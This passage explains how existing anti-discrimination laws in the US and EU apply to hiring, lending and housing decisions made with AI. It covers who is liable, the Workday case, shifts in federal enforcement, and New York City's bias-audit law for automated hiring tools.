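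Existing laws against discrimination apply to decisions made with AI, whatever the developer has promised. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also forbids neutral practices that disproportionately exclude a group, unless the employer can show they are job-related and necessary. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act protect older and disabled workers, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending, and the Fair Housing Act covers housing. EU directives on equal treatment forbid discrimination at work on grounds including sex, race, age and disability.

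These laws mainly bind the employer, lender or landlord, not the company that trained the model. In 2024 a federal judge let a rejected applicant's claims proceed against Workday, a supplier of hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The developer of a general-purpose model is less directly involved in the decision and would be harder to sue. Enforcement has also become less certain since April 2025, when President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral practices with unequal effects. Rejected applicants can still bring such cases themselves.

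New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to requiring the fairness measurements an auditor would want. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city must have had the tool independently audited for bias within the past year. It must also publish a summary of the audit, including selection-rate ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 can still comply, but a rejected applicant could use that figure as evidence in a Title VII case.
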